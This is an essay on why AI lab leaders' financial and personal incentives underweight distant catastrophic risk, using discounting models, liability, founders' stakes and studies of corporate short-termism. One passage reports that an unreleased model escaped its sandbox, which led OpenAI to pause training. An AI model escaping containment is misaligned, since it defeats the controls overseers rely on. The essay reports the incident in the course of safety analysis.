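# Aligning AI Lab Leaders' Present Interests with Distant Catastrophic Risks

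## How a leader's interests part from a distant catastrophe

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. Lab leaders, meaning the founders, chief executives and directors who decide what to train, release or halt, gain from moving fast because a new model brings in customers, investment and prestige within months. If the same model makes a catastrophe more likely, the catastrophe may come years later, and most of its victims will have had no part in the decision. Economists and lawyers have long studied mismatches of this kind in banking, nuclear power and pollution. Their remedies range from liability law and insurance to rules about pay and voting control. These all change what the person deciding stands to gain or lose, or who decides.

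### The decisions and the people who take them

Four decisions matter most: when to release a model, how large a training run to start, whether to pause a run that looks dangerous, and how much staff and computing power to spend on safety. In each case, caution has an immediate downside for the company, such as a later launch or idle chips.

The companies have written procedures for some of these choices. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends a model's safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process, so the advisers alone cannot stop a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, forbids deployment while the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. However, deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold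 is still a "holistic judgment", which the interests of whoever makes it can influence.

Under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), executives need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. The trust is a body of trustees with a say in the company's governance, and marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other developers already create.

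Leaders sometimes accept an immediate loss for the sake of safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. Rules from 2025 already required the company to halt development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement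 learning run continues. But OpenAI stopped after an incident had already happened, and a danger that has produced no incident motivates its leaders much less.

### Four gaps between private and social cost

The private cost of a decision is the part of its total cost, or social cost, that the decision-maker bears. For an AI catastrophe, the private cost is smaller than the social cost because the harm falls on others, comes late, is improbable, and exceeds what the company can pay.

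A harm that falls on people other than the person who decides is an externality, as when a factory owner profits from goods whose production pollutes the neighbours' air. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts who is exposed to 24 kinds of AI risk and who should deal with them. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The panel judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch leads to misaligned incentives, but this is an inference, because the survey recorded experts' opinions and did not observe how developers behave.

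Delay matters because a leader may have left before the harm arrives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites John Downer's explanation that managers are hard to hold accountable for preventing very rare accidents because they keep their posts for a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter. But the Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 10% or more by late 2030 for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as they were. These numbers average personal beliefs and have no accident record behind them, but in the panel's view the harm could arrive within five years, which is still a long time for a leader who reports to investors every quarter.

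People often fail to multiply small chances by large losses correctly, so a catastrophe's improbability can distort leaders' decisions. In the research that Trout reviews, people tend either to round very small probabilities down to zero or to overweight them greatly. Optimists know the average risk but believe their own is lower, while myopic people underestimate the average. Studies of managers find the same biases inside firms, though older firms in industries that have had catastrophes handle rare risks better. Experience can also mislead leaders, because one who takes a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster will usually avoid it and may conclude that there was never much danger.

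The last gap comes from limited liability, under which shareholders can lose the value of their shares but no more. Victims and creditors cannot claim the shareholders' houses or savings, so once a disaster has used up the company's assets, any further harm costs the owners nothing. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, a sum comparable with the whole value of a very large company. Trout sees little sign that the major developers would be unable to pay for the kinds of losses that commercial insurers cover, but puts the limit of such cover at about $20 billion for one company. Economic damage on the scale of OpenAI's definition would be at least ten times larger.

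### Discounting and the reversal of plans

Exponential discounting, the standard model of how delay affects value, gives a benefit or cost t years away the weight δᵗ, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. A yearly discount rate r corresponds to δ = 1/(1 + r). At 3% a year, $100 due in ten years counts as about $74 today; at 15%, about $25.

An exponential discounter may be very impatient but does not change plans merely because time passes. The relative weight they give two dates depends only on the gap between them, so someone who decides in January that waiting from June to July will be worthwhile still thinks so in June.

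Present bias breaks this consistency. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), gave the name quasi-hyperbolic to the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. If u₀ is the satisfaction a person feels now and u₁, u₂ and so on are the satisfactions of later periods, the total value is

U = u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

This is ordinary exponential discounting when β = 1, but a lower β further reduces all future value by the same factor, however long the delay. Laibson plots the curve for β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, where the first period of delay removes about 41% of the value and each further period removes only 1% of what remains.

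*Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) illustrates how a plan reverses with the example of a person who means to exercise tomorrow but naps today. A leader's plan to run a safety test can reverse in the same way. Suppose a last round of testing causes the leader 6 units of discomfort in the month it takes place, from restless investors and a frustrated product team, and brings 8 units of benefit a month later. Let δ = 1 and β = 0.5. In January, a test in June lies wholly in the future, so the discomfort and the benefit both count at half weight (−3 + 4 = +1), and the leader plans to test. In June, the discomfort is immediate and counts in full while the benefit still counts at half (−6 + 4 = −2), so the leader skips the test despite having learned nothing new since January. The reversal occurs whenever the benefit exceeds the discomfort but β times the benefit does not.

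A launch, unlike a test, brings an immediate reward. In *Doing It Now or Later*, Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999) showed that people who do not foresee their own present bias put off tasks with immediate drawbacks and do immediately rewarding things too soon. Foreseeing the bias reduces procrastination but makes people act on immediate rewards even sooner, because someone who expects to give in next month has less reason to hold out this month. A leader who foresees their own bias might therefore get the testing done but launch even earlier.

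### Present bias, impatience and bad incentives

An early release can have other causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. A present-biased leader wants in January to be careful in June, and will welcome a rule that makes it hard to back out. A leader with a steady but high discount rate never wanted to wait, so such a rule is no use to them. A remedy has to make the consequences for that leader larger or bring them closer in time. A third leader may be patient and consistent, but release early because they gain personally while others bear most of the loss. In that case, the only remedy is to change the payoffs or who decides.

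Present bias also applies to fewer rewards than the phrase suggests. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) stress in *Present Bias* that discounting models apply to when people feel pleasure or discomfort, not to when they receive or spend money. A rise in the share price hardly changes what a billionaire consumes that week, so present bias is a poor explanation for wanting a billion dollars in shares sooner. It could apply to the excitement of a launch or the relief of beating a rival.

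Strong impatience over very short delays is one sign of present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate that an exponential discounter who cared 1% more about today than tomorrow would give next year a weight of only 0.026, which nobody does. So a leader who gives up a great deal to launch a week earlier, while building data centres that will take years to pay off, cannot be a simple exponential discounter. But a rival's launch planned for the same week would explain the hurry without any bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn that researchers too readily blame present bias for behaviour with other causes, and too readily read any commitment as proof that someone is fighting it.

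Risk can also look like impatience. Ericson and Laibson point out that a perfectly patient person should discount a future reward by the chance of losing it before it arrives. If that chance is uncertain, the person's discount rate will fall with distance, as in hyperbolic discounting, without any lapse of self-control or wish for commitment. The same applies to losses. A leader might discount at 3% but see about a 10% chance each year of selling or otherwise losing their shares before a catastrophe could wipe them out. That leader will treat the catastrophe as if discounting at 15%. Requiring the leader to keep the shares would then be more effective than any appeal to patience.

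### The release example

In a hypothetical case, a company is worth $500 billion and its leader owns 2% of it, or $10 billion. Releasing a new model before testing is complete would add $50 billion to the company's value and $1 billion to the leader's stake. It would also add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe ten years later that would do $10 trillion of harm, twenty times the company's value before the release. The leader has no present bias (β = 1).

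For society, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected harm of $100 billion, or about $74 billion today when discounted at 3% a year for ten years. The gain is $50 billion, so the release leaves society about $24 billion worse off. This calculation uses the rise in the company's value as the whole social gain, which is too low if users get much more from the model than they pay for, and too high if the company merely takes business from its rivals. Extra benefits to users of more than $24 billion would make the release a net benefit to society.

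For the leader, by contrast, a catastrophe would at worst wipe out a stake worth $11 billion after the release. One percentage point of added risk is therefore an expected loss of $110 million, or about $27 million today at a discount rate of 15%, while the leader gains $1 billion from the release.

| Who does the sum (all figures hypothetical) | Gain now | Expected loss in ten years | Loss valued today | Better choice |
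|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society, at 3% | $50 billion | $100 billion | $74 billion | Hold back |
| Leader, limited liability, at 15% | $1 billion | $110 million | $27 million | Release |
| Leader, limited liability, at 3% | $1 billion | $110 million | $82 million | Release |
| Leader, unlimited liability, at 3% | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Hold back |
| Leader, unlimited liability, at 15% | $1 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | Release |

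For the same gain, society should refuse the release if it adds more than about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, while the leader, at 15%, would accept up to about 37 percentage points.

The leader's 2% stake does not cause the problem, because it reduces the leader's gain and loss in the same proportion. The other shareholders would not hold the leader back either. Together with the leader, they gain $50 billion against an expected loss of one percentage point of $550 billion, or $5.5 billion before discounting. None of them can lose more than their share of the company's value, while the total harm reaches $10 trillion.

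If liability were unlimited, a leader with a 2% stake would bear $2 billion of the expected harm. Discounted at 3% a year, that is about $1.5 billion today, more than the $1 billion gain, so a leader who made this calculation would hold back. At 15%, it is only about $0.5 billion, and the leader would go ahead with the release. Unlimited liability is more a benchmark than a workable rule, because the leader's share of the damages in an actual catastrophe would be $200 billion, about eighteen times the stake meant to cover it. These figures also leave out non-financial losses, which matter to a leader who expects to be among the victims or cares about them.

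A remedy can act at four points in this calculation. First, it can increase the size of the loss by making the company answer for more than the $550 billion it is worth. Second, it can bring the loss forward. An expected harm of $2 billion does not deter the leader when discounted at 15% over ten years, but it would if it fell due on the day of release. Third, lawmakers or the company can shift the loss from the public to the company, or from the company to the leader's own wealth. Fourth, they can leave the payoffs alone and give the decision to someone who has no share in the $50 billion.

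## What lab leaders own, want and believe

Actual lab leaders hold stakes of very different sizes, want things besides money and disagree about the danger. The release example simplifies all this by assuming a leader who owns 2% of a $500 billion company, cares only about money and puts the added risk at one percentage point.

### Shares and pay

Anthropic's founders come closest to the example. The company went public in November 2026. According to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), each of the seven founders then held between 237 and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the second-day price of $85 a share. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) puts each stake at 1.4% to 1.5% of the company.

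Salaries hardly matter beside these holdings. Chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei each earn $1.4 million a year, while a 1% move in the share price changes each one's wealth by about $200 million, or more than 140 years' salary. In 2026 each also received options and restricted stock units, which are shares promised in instalments to people who stay at the company. Gerut values these grants at about $505 million each if the company is worth $2 trillion.

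Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, so they would still be very rich if their remaining shares became worthless. Fore reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026) that the average employee stood to be worth more than $40 million, and at least 400 early hires $100 million or more. Staff who argued for a delay would therefore be arguing against their own financial interests.

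Elon Musk's potential reward is far larger. SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares before it went public in June 2026. Gerut values them at $650 billion to $700 billion if he meets every goal, including a higher market value, a human colony on Mars and data centres in space. None of the goals Gerut lists concerns the safety of AI models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he held no equity in the company. A leader without shares has no direct financial stake in the share price, though influence and reputation still depend on the company's success. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind work for corporate groups that earn most of their revenue from advertising. A single model release should therefore change the value of any shares they hold by a smaller proportion than it would at a company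 that sells little except AI.

### The pledge to give away 80%

Anthropic's founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledged shares at about $79 billion, using the last private price before the flotation. According to the company's filing, the pledges are voluntary and revocable, with no fixed timing or recipients. A founder can donate 98% of their shares and still have a say in the founders' joint vote. Two charities have also given Dario Amodei the irrevocable right to vote their shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

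If the leader in the release example made the same pledge and cared only about the money they kept, the $1 billion gain and the $110 million expected loss would both shrink to a fifth, or $200 million and $22 million, so the leader would still release the model. A leader who cares about the causes the money will support may want the gain even more than before. People eventually run out of things to buy for themselves, but a donor who expects every million dollars to save lives has nearly as much reason to want the tenth billion as the first.

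A pledge can change the decision when the leader also has a non-financial reason to hold back. Suppose conscience or fear of the consequences matters as much to the leader as $500 million. Without the pledge, the leader goes ahead for the $1 billion gain. With it, the leader keeps only $200 million and holds back, unless they also count the $800 million for charity as a gain.

If a founder donates shares soon after a successful launch, the charity bears any later loss in their value, or the buyer does if the charity sells at once. The donation also leaves the founder with less wealth from which victims could claim compensation.

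### Dying with everyone else

Some people doubt that leaders need any further incentive to avoid causing human extinction, because it would kill them and their families and make their fortunes worthless. Leaders who believe AI poses this risk would seem to have a very strong reason to be careful, and Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed a 2023 statement that calls reducing extinction risk from AI "a global priority" (quoted in Tan 2026, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*).

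An economic model makes it possible to test how strong that reason is. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by g = 10% for each year of use, with a chance δ = 1% each year of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. The first year of AI therefore brings an expected loss equal to 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. They should switch the AI off when v reaches 10.

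How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its appeal. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, v = 6 + ln c when γ = 1, and v = 7c − 1 when γ = 2.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
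| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's expected loss is 12%, more than the gain, and all three kinds of people should refuse to start. The result depends heavily on the risk figures, which Jones chose only for illustration.

The same formulas can put a value on a rich leader's own life. Suppose the one-point risk in the release example is a risk of extinction, and the leader spends $40 million a year, a thousand times the average, and expects to live another 40 years. At γ = 1, those years are worth about $21 billion to the leader. A one-point risk of losing them is equivalent to losing about $210 million, even ignoring the ten-year delay, so the leader takes the $1 billion and releases the model. At γ = 2, the same years are worth about $11 trillion, so the risk outweighs the $1 billion and the leader holds back. The survival argument therefore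 works only if the leader is cautious enough. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) wonders in passing whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse".

The leader's calculation leaves out everyone else's lives. In Jones's model the size of the population cancels out, because each person receives the same growth and runs the same risk. A lab leader receives far more of the gain than other people do but, like them, has only one life to lose. Jones calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that an ordinary American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That comes to $34 trillion for roughly 340 million Americans, compared with $210 million for the bold leader. The same paper finds that, under most of the assumptions it considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified even if people care nothing for future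 generations. People's fear for their own lives can therefore support a lot of safety spending, but only if the many people who benefit share the cost.

A leader has almost no personal incentive to avoid a catastrophe that falls short of extinction. At $10 million per life, the $10 trillion harm in the release example corresponds to a million deaths, or one person in 8,000 worldwide. Raising the chance of such an event by one percentage point adds about one in 800,000 to a typical person's risk of dying. The bold leader values avoiding that added risk at about $26,000 and the cautious one at about $14 million, so both would release the model for $1 billion. A rich person can also buy better protection and medical care than most victims, which weakens the incentive further.

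### A longer life as the prize

Self-interest can also favour speed. Advanced AI might cure diseases and slow ageing, but only people still alive when it arrives will benefit. Jones treats this as the main exception to his model's cautious results, because longer lives do not lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. In his slides, even people with γ = 3 accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI halves the death rate. Someone who expects to die of cancer cares about the total risk of death, whatever the cause.

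Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

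In Bostrom's fuller models, waiting makes sense when safety research is reducing the danger faster than people are dying. The longest delays come when safety research advances at a moderate pace, because the wait can be short if progress is rapid and there is little point in waiting if there is hardly any. He often finds it best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most once they can study the actual system.

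These models consider only people alive today and leave out future generations, for whom extinction would be a far greater loss than a delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic expected people to quote the calculation in favour of speed although it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would defend this perspective only as one part of a more plausible view, not as the right one all things considered.

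Even on its own terms, the argument gives a healthy leader less reason to hurry than it gives the old and the sick. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year. For someone facing that risk, an extra percentage point of extinction risk is worth accepting if it brings the cure forward by about five months. A healthy 40-year-old with a hypothetical 0.2% yearly chance of dying should demand about five years, far more than the few weeks gained by beating a rival.

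Fear of extinction can also weaken the motive to prepare for the future. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model people who discount the future only because they might not live to see it. If m is the yearly chance of an individual's death and M that of human extinction, a selfish person gives next year the weight (1 − m)(1 − M), so both risks have the same effect. For a person who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves, in a population of constant size, the weight is 1 − M, because births make up for individual deaths but not extinction.

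Someone who believes that extinction has become more likely therefore becomes more impatient. With a 1% yearly chance of dying, a benefit ten years away counts for about 90% of its value. Adding a 2% yearly chance of extinction reduces this to 74%, and a penalty due in ten years deters less in the same proportion. The effect depends on the risk the person believes in, whether or not that belief is correct. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people expect to reduce the extinction risk itself, which they will still pay for. Lab leaders are better placed than most people to take such measures, so the paradox applies best to a leader who thinks that other companies will cause the disaster anyway. The paper is theoretical and offers no evidence that alarmed leaders are more impatient.

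### Belief as a multiplier

A penalty for a future catastrophe deters a leader in proportion to how likely they think the catastrophe is. In the release example, the leader put the added risk at 1 percentage point. With unlimited liability and a 3% discount rate, the expected loss was $1.5 billion in today's money, more than the $1 billion gain. If the leader puts the added risk at 0.1 percentage points instead, the expected loss falls to $150 million and the release goes ahead. The leader holds back only if they put the added risk above about 0.67 percentage points. A charge that is due on the day of release and based on someone else's estimate costs the leader the same whatever they believe.

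There are reasons to expect leaders to underestimate the risks. Trout cites research reviews finding that technology founders are unusually optimistic, overconfident and tolerant of risk. Venture capital rewards those traits because it makes most of its money from a few enormous successes. But this evidence is about founders in general, and Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and has an interest in the conclusion. Leaders also know things about their own models that outsiders don't, so some of their optimism may be justified.

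Competition selects for optimistic leaders even if the average leader isn't optimistic. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize, which is called the winner's curse. Trout applies this to AI, where the company that builds the most powerful systems fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risk. A related problem, the unilateralist's curse, affects even people with purely altruistic motives. If five leaders independently judge a dangerous release, and each has a one-in-five chance of wrongly thinking it acceptable, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

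Some leaders have publicly given high estimates of the risk from AI. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of AI going very badly, and Musk in 2024 put the chance that it would end humanity at 10% to 20%. But these estimates cover the danger from AI as a whole, while the decision to release a model depends on how much that model adds to the danger. A leader can believe, without contradiction, that the chance of disaster is 25% and that their own company's next model adds nothing to it, or even reduces it.

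The Delphi panel offers an outside view. Over three rounds in late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to rate the same risks both without new precautions and assuming that companies and governments took practical ones. Without new precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, such as deception, cyberattack and weapons design, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). They put it at 16.6% for competitive dynamics, where a race leads developers to release unsafe systems. Even with precautions, their estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

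A leader who dismisses the danger entirely is therefore far from this panel's average view. However, Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their definitions of severity could move individual risks across the 10% line. Their threshold for catastrophe is also far below extinction. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Neither study estimated the effect of a single release, which determines the penalty's force, so a leader can accept all these figures and still disagree about that effect.

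### Prestige, rivalry and the case for a safer leader

One more billion dollars changes little for someone who already has twenty, so other motives may matter more. Bostrom mentions glory and influence, along with profit, as personal reasons for wanting AI sooner. The desire for prestige can encourage caution, because anyone who hopes to be remembered for a great invention has a reputation to lose if it kills people. But acclaim for a launch comes at once, while blame comes years later and may fall on several companies. Only one company can be first, so a leader who waits may lose that honour for good.

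Lab leaders have reasons beyond vanity to compete when the winner gains lasting power. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, a lab that holds back gives up the lead without making anyone safer. Tan shows that in such a race, the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt all the competitors equally may not deter any of them.

The belief that a safer company should lead is the hardest motive to counter with a financial penalty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". If powerful AI is coming anyway, a careful developer in the lead can study the most dangerous systems, show that precautions are practical and influence the rules for everyone else. In a hypothetical variant of the release example, a rival's model would add three percentage points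 to the chance of catastrophe if it came first. The leader's own model adds one and keeps the rival's off the market. In this case, the release reduces the risk by two percentage points, or $200 billion of expected harm, so holding back looks irresponsible.

Liability would still reduce the leader's expected wealth, because a court would make the company pay for the damage its model did and give it no credit for preventing harm a rival might have caused. But a leader who believes in the mission could accept that loss in order to do good. The argument's weakness is that it rests on guesses about how careless the rival is and whether an early release will stop the rival or spur it on. Leaders have a personal interest in both answers, and every company in the race can believe that it is the safest.

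Such a leader may be completely sincere. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, describes echo chambers in Silicon Valley where people "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". She thinks the test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The argument for having a safer company in the lead implies one such test, because a lead is useful for safety only if the company is willing to give some of it up. A leader whose company is well ahead but who still won't make time for another month of testing is not acting on that argument.

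## Evidence that institutions neglect the future

A lab leader answers to a board, investors and regulators, any of whom may give the future too little weight even if the leader does not. Critics have accused listed companies of short-termism for decades. Economists have tested this mainly by looking at investment, because a company that cares too little about the future should spend too little on research, equipment and other projects that pay off slowly. They can't run the same test on an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the evidence comes from studies of quarterly earnings, cancer research and disaster relief.

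### What executives do to meet a forecast

Listed US companies report earnings every quarter, and stock-market analysts publish forecasts beforehand. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) asked financial executives what their company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it looked likely to miss its target. The survey collected answers from 401 companies, with a response rate of about 10%.

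About 80% of the executives said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little of the company's value, while only 8% would change their accounting assumptions. Executives at technology companies were the most willing, with 90% saying they would cut spending and 72% that they would delay a project. In answer to another question, 78% of executives said they would give up some value for smoother earnings.

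The executives' reasons for cutting research to hit earnings targets had more to do with careers and markets than with impatience. More than three-quarters agreed that concern for a manager's outside reputation helps explain why managers want to hit the target, and one told the researchers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Investors tend to assume that a healthy company can always find another cent or two of earnings per share, so they see a small miss as a sign of hidden trouble. An executive who expects that reaction may cut research however patient they are, and many saw the sacrifice as the lesser evil. This is evidence of distorted incentives, and it would look the same even if no executive had any present bias.

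The survey records only what people said about a hypothetical quarter. The stock market alone seems unlikely to explain their answers, because executives at the 46 private companies that replied answered much as those at listed companies did, with 86% willing to cut spending and 59% willing to delay a project. Private companies have lenders to satisfy, and their executives were more concerned than those at listed companies about breaching loan agreements.

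Company accounts fit what the executives said. The economist Stephen Terry notes that reported profits bunch just above analysts' forecasts. According to the abstract of his study, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The costs of short-termism?* (2023), companies that just meet the forecast later have lower growth in research and development (R&D) and less innovation. Managers who just miss it are paid less.

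### Shares that are about to vest

The shares and options in a chief executive's pay usually vest over several years, meaning that the executive gradually becomes free to sell or exercise them. An executive about to sell gains from a high share price that quarter. But an executive who expects bad news may both sell shares and cut investment, so comparing executives who sell with those who don't would be misleading. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) instead used the amount of equity due to vest. Boards mostly set vesting dates years in advance, so the dates should have little to do with the company's prospects when the equity vests.

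The main sample covers 26,724 quarters in the careers of chief executives, using pay data for 2006 to 2010. On average, $785,000 of shares and options vested in a quarter. When the amount was one standard deviation higher, annual growth in spending on R&D and capital equipment was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets, or 11% of the average investment rate. For a company of median size, that is $1.8 million a year. Executives with more shares vesting were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance and tended to sell shares shortly afterward.

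The cuts might have been good for the companies. If chief executives generally spend too much, a few months of attention to the share price could make them drop wasteful projects. Boards might also schedule vesting for periods when they expect few opportunities. Edmans and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only grants at least two years old, which makes deliberate scheduling a less likely explanation. They saw no improvement in operating costs or sales growth, though a general drive for efficiency might have produced one. But they could not observe whether the abandoned projects would have paid off. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) describes the earlier tests as only suggestive of myopia, since many other decisions also affect a company's long-run share returns.

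Even on the least flattering reading, these executives responded sensibly to a reward tied to a particular date. Anthropic's founders have less reason to manipulate the share price in any one quarter. They kept nearly all their shares when the company went public, so the price in later years matters far more to them than the price on the day they sold the rest.

### Listed and private companies

If the stock market causes the neglect, companies without listed shares should invest more. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) tested this in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, using American companies between 2001 and 2011 and a database of private companies' accounts collected from their accounting firms. They matched each listed company with the private company closest to it in size in the same industry, which gave 11,372 yearly observations for each group.

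Each year, the private companies added buildings and equipment worth 6.8% of their total assets, compared with 3.7% for the listed ones. The private companies' investment also responded about four times as strongly to sales growth, which the researchers used as a sign of good investment opportunities.

These gaps could also mean that private owners invest too much because they enjoy running a large business. To test this, Asker and colleagues compared industries by how strongly share prices react to earnings news. In industries where prices did not react, listed and private companies were equally responsive to investment opportunities. The gap was wider where prices reacted more strongly, because listed companies were less responsive there while private ones were just as responsive as elsewhere. Companies that went public without raising new money also invested more in the five years before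 going public than afterwards. Together, these results make short-termism a better explanation than owners' enjoyment of running a large business.

These findings apply poorly to the leading AI companies, though. About 71% of the listed companies in the matched sample came from the smallest tenth of all listed companies. The largest tenth, where Alphabet, Meta and now Anthropic belong, responded to opportunities more strongly than the private companies did. The private-company data also leave out R&D, a large part of an AI company's investment.

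Other studies that Asker and colleagues review reach different conclusions. Gilje and Taillard found that listed natural-gas producers respond more to gas prices than private ones. Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan found that manufacturers did not become more productive after leaving the stock market, which is hard to explain if escaping short-term pressure was an important reason for leaving.

### Share prices that discount too heavily

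Investors themselves may undervalue distant profits. *The Short Long* (Haldane and Davies, 2011), a Bank of England speech, compared the share prices of 624 British and American companies with the dividends and later prices that investors could reasonably have expected. Its model discounts each future payment for the interest rate and the company's risk, then multiplies the result by xᵗ, where t is the number of years until the payment arrives. If investors discount correctly, x is 1, while an x of 0.95 means they take off a further, unjustified 5% for every year of delay.

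A small error of this kind can reverse the ranking of two projects. In one example from the speech, two projects each cost $60. The slow one pays $28 a year in years six to ten ($140 in all), and the fast one pays $16 a year in years one to five ($80 in all). With correct discounting, the slow project's payments are worth $73 today and the fast project's $63. At x = 0.95, they appear to be worth $49 and $55, so an investor prefers the fast project and thinks neither is worth its cost.

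Haldane and Davies estimated x at about 0.94 for 1995 to 2004 and put the excess discounting at 5% to 10% a year. For information technology companies, the estimate was even lower, at 0.89. But the estimate for 1985 to 1994 was 1.00, meaning no short-termism, and x was significantly below 1 in only nine of the 20 years. The simple average of the yearly estimates was 0.99. In the formula, x has the same effect as the allowance for risk, so any risk that the researchers failed to measure would look like short-termism, which matters for risky companies. *Measuring the costs of short-termism* (Davies, Haldane and colleagues, 2014) later estimated the potential costs of such discounting for investment.

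The release example assumes impatience of about this size. A leader who discounts at 15% when society discounts at 3% behaves as if x were 0.90, at the upper end of Haldane and Davies's range. Unlike present bias, this impatience is steady. An investor with a low x will undervalue safety research as much next year as today, and so never reverses a plan.

Haldane and Davies also mention a 2011 PwC survey of executives at large British companies. Most preferred £250,000 the next day to £450,000 in three years, which implies a discount rate above 20% a year. The question offered only one pair of dates, so the answers could reflect present bias, steady impatience or doubt about whether the later payment would arrive.

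### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

The delays in these company studies are mostly short, but *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines decisions whose results can take more than ten years to appear. A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. A trial may show this within months for advanced cancer, but it takes years for early cancer because those patients survive longer. The paper compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments. A private company funded the trial for advanced disease, which took three years, while the US National Cancer Institute funded the trial for early disease, which took 18 years.

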